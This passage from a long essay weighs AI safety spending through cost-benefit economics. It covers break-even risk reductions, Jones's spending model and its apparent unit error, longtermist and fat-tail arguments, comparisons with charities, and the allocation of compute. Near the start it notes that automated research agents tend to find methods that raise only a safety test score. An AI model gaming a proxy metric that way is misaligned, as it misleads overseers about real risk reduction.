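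The agents' methods did not always work in other settings. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied the method poorly.

A later experiment went better. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 had spent 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. They closed 65% of the gap between that version and a perfect score on a set of safety tests. The released Opus 4.8, which went through the company's normal safety training, closed 72%. This is good evidence that the approach can work on a commercial model, although Anthropic warns that some failures are too rare or too new for any test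 to exist.

The cost of raising a test score has fallen sharply, but we don't know how far the cost of reducing risk has fallen. If anything, automation makes the proxy problem worse, because agents that try hundreds of methods are good at finding ones that improve only the score. As with Anthropic's classifiers, the savings apply to only part of the cost, because people still have to design the test and check the answer.

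### How much money the field can use

An extra $1 billion a year would pay for 2,500 people at $400,000 each, including their computing and other expenses. That is more than twice the roughly 1,100 full-time workers Stephen McAleese counted in 2025. Few people have the right skills, and new workers need managers and organisations to join. If funding grows faster than the workforce, much of it will go into higher pay for existing staff. A 20% rise for 1,100 people earning $300,000 would cost $66 million a year and at first buy no more research, though it might attract recruits later.

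Returns also diminish because sensible funders pay for the best projects first. Suppose the best $50 million of projects produce $10 of benefit per dollar, the next $100 million produce $3, and the next $350 million produce 80 cents. The last $350 million does less good than it costs, even though the full $500 million produces an average of $2.16 per dollar. The funder should spend $150 million and save the rest until better projects appear.

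This could soon be a practical problem. ChinaTalk estimates that Western philanthropists give $250–600 million a year to AI safety, and predicts that the total will be well over $1 billion next year, after companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Leicht, in *The Flood*, expects many newly rich AI lab employees to put money into American AI policy, where only a handful of advocacy organisations can use it.

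In politics, an extra dollar can do too little good or even do harm. Leicht argues that overly narrow and visible spending provokes opponents, and that heavy industry spending has already led some candidates to avoid talking about AI. He wants donors to build a wider range of organisations before the money arrives. He admits some bias because he liked a bill that the existing groups opposed, but his point about building capacity doesn't depend on whether the bill was good.

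In China, people who want to work on AI safety are easier to find than money to pay them. According to ChinaTalk, independent safety work there has almost no funding, and ambitious graduates who care about the subject still need another job. Foreign donors may have no lawful way to fund this work on any scale, even though the first dollar might do a great deal of good and a share argument would make it look like an outstanding opportunity. A 2016 law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through an approved Chinese partner, under the supervision of the public security authorities. In the years that followed, many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80–90% of their money from abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home. Chinese charities must also work under the leadership of the Communist Party, and most domestic giving goes to established causes such as health and education.

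### Money that would have come anyway

A grant adds less benefit than the project it funds produces if someone else would have funded that project. Suppose a donor funds a project that produces $5 of benefit per dollar, and there is a 70% chance that another donor would have funded it. If the second donor instead funds something that produces $3 per dollar, the grant's expected benefit is 0.3 × $5 + 0.7 × $3, or $3.60 per dollar. If the second donor's alternative produces no benefit, the grant's expected benefit falls to $1.50 per dollar.

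A charity's grant can also do harm if it pays for safety research that an AI company would have funded itself, because the company can then spend the money it saves on capability research. The charity would record a safety grant, although its main effect was to speed up the next model. In other cases, a grant can attract more money to safety research, for example when a government agrees to match it or when other donors trust the first donor's judgment.

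Sometimes another funder would have paid for the project later. If a lot of new funding is expected in a year, a grant today may only let the project start a year sooner. That could still be valuable, particularly if dangerous systems might arrive within a few years, but the funder should count only the benefit of the extra year, not of the whole project.

A funder can get some evidence of how much its grants add by following the applicants it turns down. Its grants to similar applicants are probably adding little if most of the good ones go ahead with money from elsewhere, and nearly their full value if most give up and take other jobs.

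## Putting a money value on the reduced risk

To compare a measure's benefit with its cost, an analyst has to estimate how much the measure lowers the probability of a disaster and then put a money value on that disaster. For human extinction, the simplest method is to multiply the number of people who would die by the value of a statistical life (VSL).

About 330 million people live in the United States. At $10 million each, the loss of all of them comes to $3,300 trillion. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million is therefore worth

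330 million × $10 million × 1/1,000,000 = $3.3 billion.

That is $10 per American. The calculation excludes people in other countries and people not yet born, so an advocate can use it with an audience that cares about neither.

### Break-even risk reduction

Dividing a measure's total cost by the $3,300 trillion loss gives its break-even risk reduction.

| Measure | Total cost | Break-even fall in the chance of extinction |
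|---|---|---|
| Doubling the yearly budget of CAISI, the US testing institute | $10 million | 0.003 in a million |
| A check costing a tenth of a cent on a billion queries a day | $365 million a year | 0.11 in a million |
| The hypothetical safety proposal | $1 billion | 0.30 in a million |
| A much larger programme | $100 billion | 30 in a million |
| 1% of US GDP | $300 billion | 91 in a million |

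If the chance that AI causes extinction is 1%, a $1 billion measure has to remove one part in 33,000 of that chance to break even. Any particular measure still needs evidence that it would do so. Most people who accept the 1% will feel sure that $1 billion could achieve such a small reduction, and they may be right, but a programme aimed at the wrong problem removes no risk, and one that speeds up capability research may add some. The break-even figure shows what the two sides disagree about. Someone who accepts the $3,300 trillion valuation and still thinks the $1 billion would do too little good has to argue that it would lower the chance of extinction by less than 0.3 in a million.

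### Jones's model

Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) is the best-known attempt to work out how much a society should spend, and not just whether one measure is worth its cost. It begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans cut back their economic activity so much to avoid the disease that the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so similar spending might be reasonable. Jones doesn't rely heavily on the comparison, and grants that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

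He relies more on the VSL. The $100,000 a person would pay to avoid a 1% chance of death is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000), but it protects decades of remaining life, so it makes sense to spread the payment over several years. If the danger arrives within 20 years, the payment comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. That would be the right amount only if the money removed the whole risk, and the model is meant to allow for spending that removes only part of it.

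In the model, one person stands for everyone. This person has an income y and divides it between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. At the end of a period of perhaps ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. If that doesn't happen, the person gets the rest of their life, worth V. They choose x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV,

where u(c) is the satisfaction that consumption brings and β is a discount because V comes later.

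1. At the best choice, moving one more dollar from consumption to safety costs exactly as much satisfaction as it gains. In symbols, u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV, where u′(c) is the satisfaction from one more dollar of consumption and −δ′(x) is the fall in risk from one more dollar of safety.
2. Multiply both sides by x and divide them by u′(c) × c. The left side becomes x/c. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, x/c is the same as s/(1 − s).
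3. The right side then splits into three factors:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01, so 1% more spending would cut a 1% risk to 0.9999%. He uses 1% for the risk. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times a year's consumption of $56,000. These low values give 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.018, so the person should spend about 1.8% of income on safety.

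The full version needs an assumption about how much spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, half of the 1% risk can't be removed at any price, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest, leaving a total risk of 0.75%. He then changes one assumption at a time.

| Scenario | Best share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| The risk starts at 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
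| The risk starts at 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| The person also values one future generation | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best share to spend is lower if spending is either less effective or more effective. If money reduces the risk only a little, it is not worth spending much, and if it reduces the risk a lot, less of it is enough.

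The best amount to spend on safety is zero when even the first dollar is worth less than a dollar of consumption. Jones's approximate test for this multiplies the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (0.5 in the baseline), the number of years (10) and the value of eliminating all the removable risk, in years of GDP (0.6). If the product is below 1, the best amount is zero. The product is 3 in the baseline, but it falls to 0.3 if the starting risk is 0.1%, or to 0.6 if spending is five times less effective.

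Because nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including a starting risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he raised the upper limit on the starting risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13%. In slides from August 2025, he concluded that spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is "straightforward to justify".

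### A problem with the units

Jones's large percentages are hard to reconcile with his own value of life. In the baseline, eliminating all the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and eliminates only two-thirds of that risk, a reduction worth 40% of one year's GDP.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The March 2025 paper measures safety spending as a fraction of ten years' income, but the value of life as a multiple of one year's income. This overstates the return on safety spending by a factor of ten. With the same unit for both, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline returns about 42 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero. The 1.8% from the low values becomes 1.8% of one year's GDP spread over the decade, or about 0.18% a year.

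The correction weakens the argument but does not refute it. For the United States, 0.18% of GDP is about $54 billion a year, hundreds of times the combined budgets of the American and British AI testing institutes. The result also depends heavily on the starting risk. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk is 5% and the other baseline values stay the same, the best level of spending in the corrected model is about 8% of GDP a year. A reader who accepts the survey can therefore still defend very large spending, but to do so at a risk of 1% they would need to believe that spending reduces risk more effectively than the baseline assumes.

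### An assumed effectiveness

Nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk. Jones chose his effectiveness values to cover a wide range, and he notes in his slides that his willingness-to-pay calculation is incomplete without an answer to "how effective is mitigation?" His baseline implies that the first $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.12 in a million. The break-even figure is 0.30 in a million, so spending that was three times as effective would roughly pay for itself.

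The first $1 billion may well be that effective, because the baseline curve is almost straight at low levels of spending. On that curve, the thousandth $1 billion does about 98% as much good as the first. This is hard to believe, because the field would run out of people long before it had spent $1 trillion.

For the same reason, a justified maximum is little help in judging whether the next dollar would be well spent. Suppose that a perfect defence against AI risk would be worth $5 trillion to a country that now spends $1 billion on reducing it. An advocate can't conclude that a second billion would be a good buy, because the $5 trillion is the value of removing the whole risk, while the value of the second billion depends on how much it would reduce the risk.

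In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, prepared for a 2025 conference, Federal Reserve Bank of New York economist Lashkari calls the paper "admirably bold" but asks what exactly the money would buy. During the pandemic, people knew what the precautions were and could see what they cost, but it is less clear what counts as an investment in AI safety. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing AI risk would also affect how fast companies develop AI. If the best safety measure is to go slower, the loss is delayed growth and medicine, which a research budget doesn't measure.

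He also questions the surveys behind the risk estimates. Respondents may push small probabilities towards the middle of the scale or be swayed by a question's framing, and critics say the best-known survey asks its questions from the point of view of people already worried about extinction. If respondents who really believed 0.5% wrote 5%, the best share in the corrected model would fall from about 8% to zero.

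Some people prefer to plan for the worst when they can't put a probability on a danger, which economists call *ambiguity aversion*. Lashkari suggests adding it to the model, where it could raise or lower spending. Someone who thinks the risk is somewhere between 0.1% and 10% would act as if it were 10% and spend more. But someone who is unsure whether a measure works would act as if it did nothing, and wouldn't fund it.

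Jones's last suggestion is to let people learn over time. The person in his model makes one decision and sticks to it for the whole period, while a real government could spend a moderate amount now, watch how AI develops and revise its budget. Being able to revise the budget favours research whose results would change later decisions, but it helps less if the danger could arrive before anyone has learned much.

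### Adding concern for other people

In Jones's baseline model, people are entirely selfish. A later extension adds foreign aid as a third use of income, alongside consumption and AI safety. It estimates how much countries care about people abroad from the part of their aid budgets spent on saving lives. Reducing extinction risk protects all 8 billion people, so even slight concern for each of them adds up, and the best level of spending on AI safety rises from 1.8% of GDP to 4%.

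This reasoning is attractive because it requires only that a government be consistent, but a sceptic can use the same budgets to argue the opposite. For foreign lives to double the $3,300 trillion loss, Americans would have to value each one at about $420,000. Yet rich countries let many people die whom they could save for a few thousand dollars each. A government that stops giving aid at that point seems to value a stranger's life at a few thousand dollars, which would add only about 1% to the loss. The 4% is also based on Jones's 1.8%, so the problem with the units affects it too.

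### Whether the VSL fits a shared catastrophe

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) from how much extra pay people demand for dangerous jobs, or what they will spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. The risks involved are small, often around 1 in 10,000 a year. Applying a VSL to a large risk can give absurd answers, because nobody can pay more than they have.

Multiplying the VSL by the reduction in risk works well enough for a measure that lowers the risk by one in a million or even by a percentage point, but badly for one that would remove most of a very large risk. Take someone with 40 years to live, whose remaining life is worth 180 years of consumption, and suppose that extra consumption brings less and less satisfaction, as in Jones's baseline. To remove an immediate 1% risk of death, this person would give up 4.3% of their consumption for the rest of their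 life, close to the 4.5% that the VSL gives. To remove a 10% risk, they would give up 31%, while the VSL gives 45%. To remove a 50% risk, they would give up 69%, while the VSL gives an impossible 225%.

A risk that everyone faces together also differs from many separate ones. One person can borrow to pay for a dangerous operation, but if every household on Earth wanted to give up a year's income at once, there would be nobody to borrow from, which is a reason to use a lower VSL. But most people would find it worse to die along with their children and everything they had worked for than to die alone. Studies of wages and bicycle helmets don't capture that difference, so the VSL is probably too low for extinction, though nobody knows by how much.

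Assumptions about people's preferences matter even more when the question is whether to build a dangerous technology at all. In an earlier model described in his slides, Jones supposed that AI would raise growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. Under one common formula for satisfaction, people would accept a 33% chance of extinction for that growth. Under formulas in which the benefit of extra wealth shrinks faster, they would accept 2% or less. If AI also halved death rates from disease, even these more cautious people would accept about 25%, because the lower risk of dying from disease would offset the risk of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* uses its own formula and growth of 30% a year, and puts the highest acceptable one-off risk at 0.28%. The highest and lowest of these limits differ by a factor of more than 100, and surveys of AI experts cannot settle which is right because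 the disagreement is about people's preferences.

### Future generations

Counting people not yet born can multiply the value of a measure by millions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument in 2013 with numbers he considered conservative, and Thorstad (2023) sets it out in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. If one billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point then saves 100 million lives on average.

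At $10 million a life, that tiny reduction would be worth $1,000 trillion, more than eight years of world output. The benefit to living Americans alone would be worth $33 million. The larger sum uses the value of a statistical life (VSL) well beyond its purpose, since future people can't tell anyone what they would pay to reduce a risk. But it shows that future people account for almost all of the total if their lives count as much as present ones.

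In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object that arguments like Bostrom's imply unacceptable policies. A government that accepted them would have to build sealed underground colonies and pay researchers to abandon slightly risky work, funded by cuts to pensions and medical care, and voters would remove it from office. One reply is that a government can give future people some weight without letting them outweigh everyone alive. Another is that many moral traditions regard human extinction as especially terrible for reasons other than the number of future lives lost, such as what each generation owes to the ones before it.

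Shulman and Thornley think governments can justify much more spending without any of this. They describe a ten-year set of American measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion, and claim that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. They deliberately use cautious values:

1. The catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of under 9 billion, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
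2. Across 330 million people, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The measures pass the cost-benefit test, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. The benefit is more than 20 times the cost if the risk falls by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, and the other inputs are set less cautiously. The margin is smaller if the government values years of life instead of whole lives. At $100,000 per healthy year, the cautious estimate of the benefit is only $412 billion, and at $50,000 it would be about half the cost.

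The argument depends mostly on the estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley support with a thought experiment. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds consistent with what we know about ours, and they judge that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes their estimate clear but adds no evidence for it.

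Their case is also mostly about pandemics. AI safety and governance receive up to $10 billion of roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, so the whole set could pass the test even if the AI portion did nothing. The AI portion's own break-even figure is therefore a better one to debate than the total. On the cautious values, $10 billion has to lower the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 15 in a million, to break even.

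### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad argues that calculations like Bostrom's greatly inflate the value of the far future, even if future lives matter as much as present ones. His first objection is that Bostrom's "tiny" reduction would require a very large fall in risk. Humanity faces some risk of extinction in every century, and all the future lives Bostrom counts will exist only if it survives all of those centuries. To have even a 10^−8 chance of lasting ten million centuries, humanity would need a risk of no more than about two in a million per century. Many longtermists put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, so the risk would have to fall about a hundred-thousandfold and stay that low, which nobody alive today can ensure.

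A more realistic assumption is that a measure lowers the risk only in this century. Suppose the risk is r in every century. If humanity survives this one, it can expect 1/r centuries in total, including this one, so lowering this century's risk by f adds f/r centuries on average. If r is 20%, lowering this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points adds 0.005 centuries. With Bostrom's assumed population of one billion, that is 5 million lives, whereas his method would give 10 trillion.

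Under this formula, a fall in risk of 0.1 percentage points is worth 20 times as much when the risk is 1% in every century as when it is 20%, because a humanity that survives has a longer future ahead of it. *High risk, low reward*, another paper by Thorstad, argues in its abstract that across a range of assumptions, being very worried about extinction is a reason to value prevention less, although people with that worry usually take it as a reason to value prevention more.

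Thorstad applies these corrections to a published estimate for biosecurity, in which a $250 billion programme cuts the risk of biological extinction by 1%. In the most favourable version of the estimate, the programme saves a year of life for between 12.5 cents and $5. Allowing for a 20% risk per century from all causes raises the cost to between $50 and $200. If the programme also lowers the risk only in this century, the cost is between $250 and $1,000. In a less favourable version, the cost rises from $18–50 to $35,000–100,000. Governments often pay tens of thousands of dollars to save a year of life, so the programme can pass an ordinary cost-benefit test even at the corrected costs. But it no longer beats the best health charities, which Thorstad estimates can save a year of life for about $100.

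The main reply is that the risk won't stay the same. Perhaps humanity is in a "time of perils", when it is powerful enough to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned how to prevent that. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one, humanity can expect about 10,000 more centuries if it survives this one. Cutting this century's risk by 0.1 percentage points is then worth an expected ten centuries, or 10 billion lives. AI gives some reason to expect this pattern, because people may have to solve the problem of controlling it only once. Thorstad answers that the evidence for such a steep and permanent fall in risk is weak, and the risk would have to stay low for a million years despite every new technology.

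A longtermist who doubts the time-of-perils story can still get a large number of expected lives. Even a 1% chance that the story is true contributes 100 million, 20 times as many as the constant-risk story. The estimate then depends almost entirely on a scenario that the longtermist considers unlikely.

### Tiny and unknown probabilities

When the possible loss is enormous, a guessed probability can justify almost any spending. Suppose the promoter of a $1 million project claims it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving Bostrom's 10^16 lives. The project would then save 10,000 lives on average, at $100 each. A critic might put the chance at one in a quadrillion, which raises the cost to $100,000 per life. Nobody has evidence to distinguish the two probabilities, or to show that the project isn't equally likely to cause extinction. Even if the promoter accepts the critic's probability,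 assuming a future with a thousand times as many people brings the cost back to $100 per life.

Some philosophers respond that we should ignore probabilities below a certain size. This rules out the promoter's argument, but it would also reject a thousand measures that each lower the risk by one in a million, although together they would lower it by 0.1 percentage points. Wearing a seat belt on a single short trip also has only a tiny probability of preventing death, but it is sensible because records of millions of trips show what seat belts do, whereas no evidence supports the promoter's number.

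Many arguments for AI safety are somewhere in between. They often use a risk estimate of 1% or 10%, which is not tiny. The small number is the amount by which one grant or one rule would reduce that risk. If there is good reason to think that a large research effort would lower the risk by a percentage point, one in a million might be a reasonable estimate for a ten-thousandth of that effort. If the only support for the one in a million is that it sounds modest, the argument has the same weakness as the promoter's.

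In his 2009 paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that expected losses can grow without limit even when no one makes up a number. The paper is about distributions with *fat tails*, in which the probability of a very bad outcome falls only slowly as the outcome gets worse. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, a 0.5% chance of losing $3 trillion, a 0.25% chance of losing $9 trillion, and so on. The expected losses are $10 billion, $15 billion and $22.5 billion, and each step adds more than the last, so the total has no limit. If the probability instead fell by a factor of ten at each step, each step would add less than the last and the total would be about $14 billion.

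Weitzman argued that limited data can produce fat tails. If we have to estimate how variable the climate is from a short record, we must give extremes a higher probability than if we knew. He combined this with a standard formula in which a dollar becomes ever more valuable as people approach having nothing. Under those assumptions, a society would give up almost all its present consumption to secure a little more in the worst futures. He didn't recommend doing so. He concluded that the result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend mainly on where the analyst caps the worst case, a decision that is hidden in many analyses.

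William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*. He argued that the result holds only under special conditions, where the tail is fat enough and the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would pay nearly everything they have to remove even the faintest chance of total ruin, and people plainly don't behave that way. Society can also learn and change course before the worst happens.

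Both of them have a point about AI. If the loss is finite, such as the $3,300 trillion for living Americans, the expected benefit can't become infinite, so Nordhaus's objection to unlimited values holds. But that cap depends on choosing to count only living Americans, and an analyst could instead count 10^16 future lives. His point about changing course is also less reassuring if an AI disaster would unfold over weeks rather than decades.

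An analyst can sometimes use past events instead of guessing. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad come about once a century. Shulman and Thornley calculate that the country should pay up to $32 billion a year to lower the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points. An advocate could use a similar method for AI security breaches, though not for extinction.

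When there is no historical record to estimate from, it is more honest to report break-even figures under several definitions of the loss than a single expected benefit. The table shows these figures for a measure that costs $1 billion.

| Loss that the measure might prevent | Size of the loss | Break-even fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| A large economic disaster | $1 trillion | 1,000 in a million |
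| Shulman and Thornley's catastrophe, on their cautious values | $646 trillion | 1.5 in a million |
| The death of every American, at $10 million each | $3,300 trillion | 0.3 in a million |
| The death of everyone alive, at $10 million each | $80,000 trillion | 0.01 in a million |
| The loss of Bostrom's 10^16 lives, at $10 million each | 10^23 dollars | 0.00000001 in a million |

A measure that passes in the second row can be justified without the last row. If it passes only in the last row, its supporters are relying on the far future and should say so.

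The estimated fall in risk needs a range too. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the $1 billion achieves nothing, a 40% chance that it lowers the risk by 0.2 in a million and a 10% chance that it lowers it by 5 in a million. The average is 0.58 in a million, worth $1.9 billion to living Americans, so the measure passes, but only because of the 10% chance of a very good result. If a pilot study could show in advance which case is true, the funder could pay the $1 billion only in the good one. That would raise the expected gain from about $0.9 billion to $1.55 billion, so the pilot would be worth up to about $640 million.

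## Comparing other uses of the money and deciding who pays

### Life-saving charities

A safety measure that saves an expected life for $1 million easily passes a cost-benefit test based on the value of a statistical life (VSL). But the same $1 million would save 200 lives through GiveWell's recommended charities, at about $5,000 each. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that AI safety is the best use of a donor's money.

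The test suits a government deciding how to protect its own citizens. If the United States funds a safety measure, the money will probably come from taxpayers or from domestic programmes such as road safety, rather than from malaria prevention abroad. Taking $1 billion from a programme that saves one American life per $10 million means 100 fewer lives saved. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.3 in a million saves about as many American lives on average. This reply identifies what the measure would displace, but it doesn't show that governments are right to spend so little on foreigners.

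A donor who can give anywhere has to compare the cost per life directly:

cost per expected life saved = total cost / (fall in probability × number of people who would die)

The table applies this to a $1 billion measure that protects all 8 billion people.

| Fall in the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 in a million | 2,400 | $417,000 |
| 5 in a million | 40,000 | $25,000 |
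| 25 in a million | 200,000 | $5,000 |
| 100 in a million | 800,000 | $1,250 |

The measure matches the charities' cost per life if it reduces the risk by 25 in a million, which is about 80 times the government's break-even figure. The value of a statistical life is 2,000 times the charities' cost per life, but the gap between the break-even figures is smaller because the donor counts 24 times as many people as the government does.

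Whether AI safety beats the charities therefore depends on the assumed fall in risk. If the chance of extinction is 1%, the $1 billion has to remove 1/400 of that risk to match the charities. On Jones's baseline curve, the first $1 billion would save lives for about $1 million each, making the charities about 200 times more cost-effective. Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme would cost at most $80,000 per life saved on their cautious estimate of the fall in risk, and $16,000 on the estimate they consider more realistic. The programme is good value for the American government but poor value for a donor who counts only people alive today. A small project can still be more cost-effective than a large programme is on average. A $1 million project would match the charities if it lowered the chance of extinction by 25 in a billion.

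Several adjustments move the threshold:

- The charities mostly save young children. If each of them gains 60 years, while the average person alive has 40 left, the threshold rises from 25 to 37.5 in a million.
- If the charities could use another $1 billion only at $10,000 per life, the threshold falls to 12.5 in a million.
- If the donor also values future people, and expects five of them for every person alive today, the threshold falls to about 4 in a million.

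A donor should also reduce an estimate based on guesswork before comparing it with one based on randomised trials. When many people guess at the benefits of their projects, the highest guesses tend to be too high.

### Several projects at once

A government can also go wrong by evaluating each project separately. Martin and Pindyck (2015) argue in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if the benefit of averting each one exceeds the cost. Each project lowers the income left for everything else, so paying for the next one is a greater sacrifice.

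Suppose a society has an income of 100 and its satisfaction is the natural logarithm of what it has left to consume. Four projects each cost 20, and each prevents a catastrophe whose expected harm is 0.30 units of satisfaction.

| Project | Income left | Satisfaction given up | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Second | 60 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Third | 40 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Fourth | 20 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

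Any of the four would pass a cost-benefit test on its own, because it would cost 0.22 and bring a benefit of 0.30. But the society should stop after two. All four together would cost 1.61 and bring a benefit of only 1.20, which is worse than doing nothing.

This effect matters only when projects take a large share of income. Thirty safety measures at $1 billion each would cost about 0.1% of US GDP in total, so paying for the last would be barely harder than paying for the first. But a country could not spend 15.8% of GDP, the figure in Jones's baseline, on each of AI, nuclear war, pandemics and several other dangers at once.

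Projects can also make one another more valuable. Suppose people face two independent dangers, each with a 50% chance of killing everyone. Removing one danger raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, and removing the other then raises it to 100%. If each project costs as much as people would pay for 30 percentage points of survival, neither is worth doing alone, but doing both adds 75 points for the price of 60. A government therefore needs to compare whole packages of projects when the costs or the dangers are large.

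### Taking compute from customers or from research

An AI company that wants more compute for safety research has to take it from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models the choice between taking it from customers and taking it from capability research. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

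Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later risk. At a 5% share of compute, a year of research cuts later monthly risk by about 64%. Extra compute has diminishing returns, so nearly tripling the share to 14.8% makes this knowledge grow only 36% faster.

A regulator then minimises the probability of catastrophe within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period (about two months' worth), and no stage of AI progress may arrive more than 12 months late.

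Taking compute from customers reduces the services they get now but delays nothing. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but leaves people exposed to each stage for longer. In the baseline, a percentage point of compute taken from research removes 25% more danger than one taken from customers.

Slower research also costs customers something, because better models arrive later. Once the takeoff period ends, the company no longer needs compute for capability research and can give it to customers, so a delay also postpones that. Which source is cheaper depends on how much compute customers can use afterwards:

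- If they can use more than 63.5% of the total, delay is expensive and the extra safety compute should come from customers. At 95%, taking it from customers removes about a third more danger per unit of lost service.
- If they can use less than 63.5%, capability research is the cheaper source. At 45%, it has an advantage of about a third.

If the company devotes a constant 14.8% of its compute to safety, all of it taken from customers, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. It falls to 51% if the company does most of the safety research early, starting with more than a third of its compute and returning to 5% halfway up the capability scale. Early research takes less from customers, because the company has less compute and weaker models to offer them at that stage, and the resulting knowledge provides protection from then on. If the probability at full speed is 25% rather than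 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%.

These figures come from assumed parameters, so they are not evidence that safety research works. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the 25% is a lower alternative. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause would lower the 75% to 40%, an estimate again based on that group's judgment. Gan also assumes that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In one variant of the model where the danger continues, a constant rule with the same limit on lost services leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

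The threshold is also uncertain. It falls from 63.5% to 43% if the value of services to customers diminishes more slowly, and rises above 100% if it diminishes much faster, in which case research is always the cheaper source. Research is also the cheaper source whenever it uses more than 64% of compute. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, which Gan reads as a reason to take compute from research. But that share includes free users and the company's internal use, so research alone may be below 64%.

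The case for giving safety more compute holds even if these numbers are far off. At Anthropic's recent revenue of $68 billion a year, two months of services bring in about $12 billion. Giving up that revenue to reduce the risk of a $3,300 trillion loss breaks even if the probability of catastrophe falls by about 4 in a million, and in Gan's baseline it falls by 24 percentage points. Even if services became 100 times as valuable during the takeoff period, the research could be several hundred times less effective and still be worth the cost, though it would need to have some effect.

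### Why a company may refuse a cheap measure

A company has little reason to buy a measure that mainly protects other people. Suppose three AI companies could each adopt a measure that costs $10 million and prevents $50 million of expected harm. Each company would bear 10% of any harm, whichever of them caused it, and the public would bear the other 70%.

| Arrangement | Cost to one company | Benefit to that company | Net result |
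|---|---|---|---|
| It acts alone | $10 million | $5 million | −$5 million |
| A rule binds all three | $10 million | $15 million | +$5 million |
| It must pay for all the harm it causes | $10 million | $50 million | +$40 million |
| It acts alone with a $6 million subsidy | $4 million | $5 million | +$1 million |

A company that acts alone loses $5 million, although the measure's benefit to society is five times its cost. It may lose more if it raises prices and customers move to rivals that skipped the measure. Under a common rule, each company also benefits when its two rivals adopt the measure, and none can undercut the others by skipping it. A company can therefore sincerely support a law requiring a measure it refuses to adopt voluntarily. Bueno de Mesquita, who co-wrote a 2026 model of the AI race, made a similar point in the UChicago News article *Competition may push AI firms to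 favor speed over safety*.

### When the market rewards safety

For ordinary accidents, competition can push companies towards safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model and several competing firms that build products on it. Travel agencies, for example, might use the model in a chatbot that sometimes gives customers bad legal advice. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers.

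A firm's cost per unit of output is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β,

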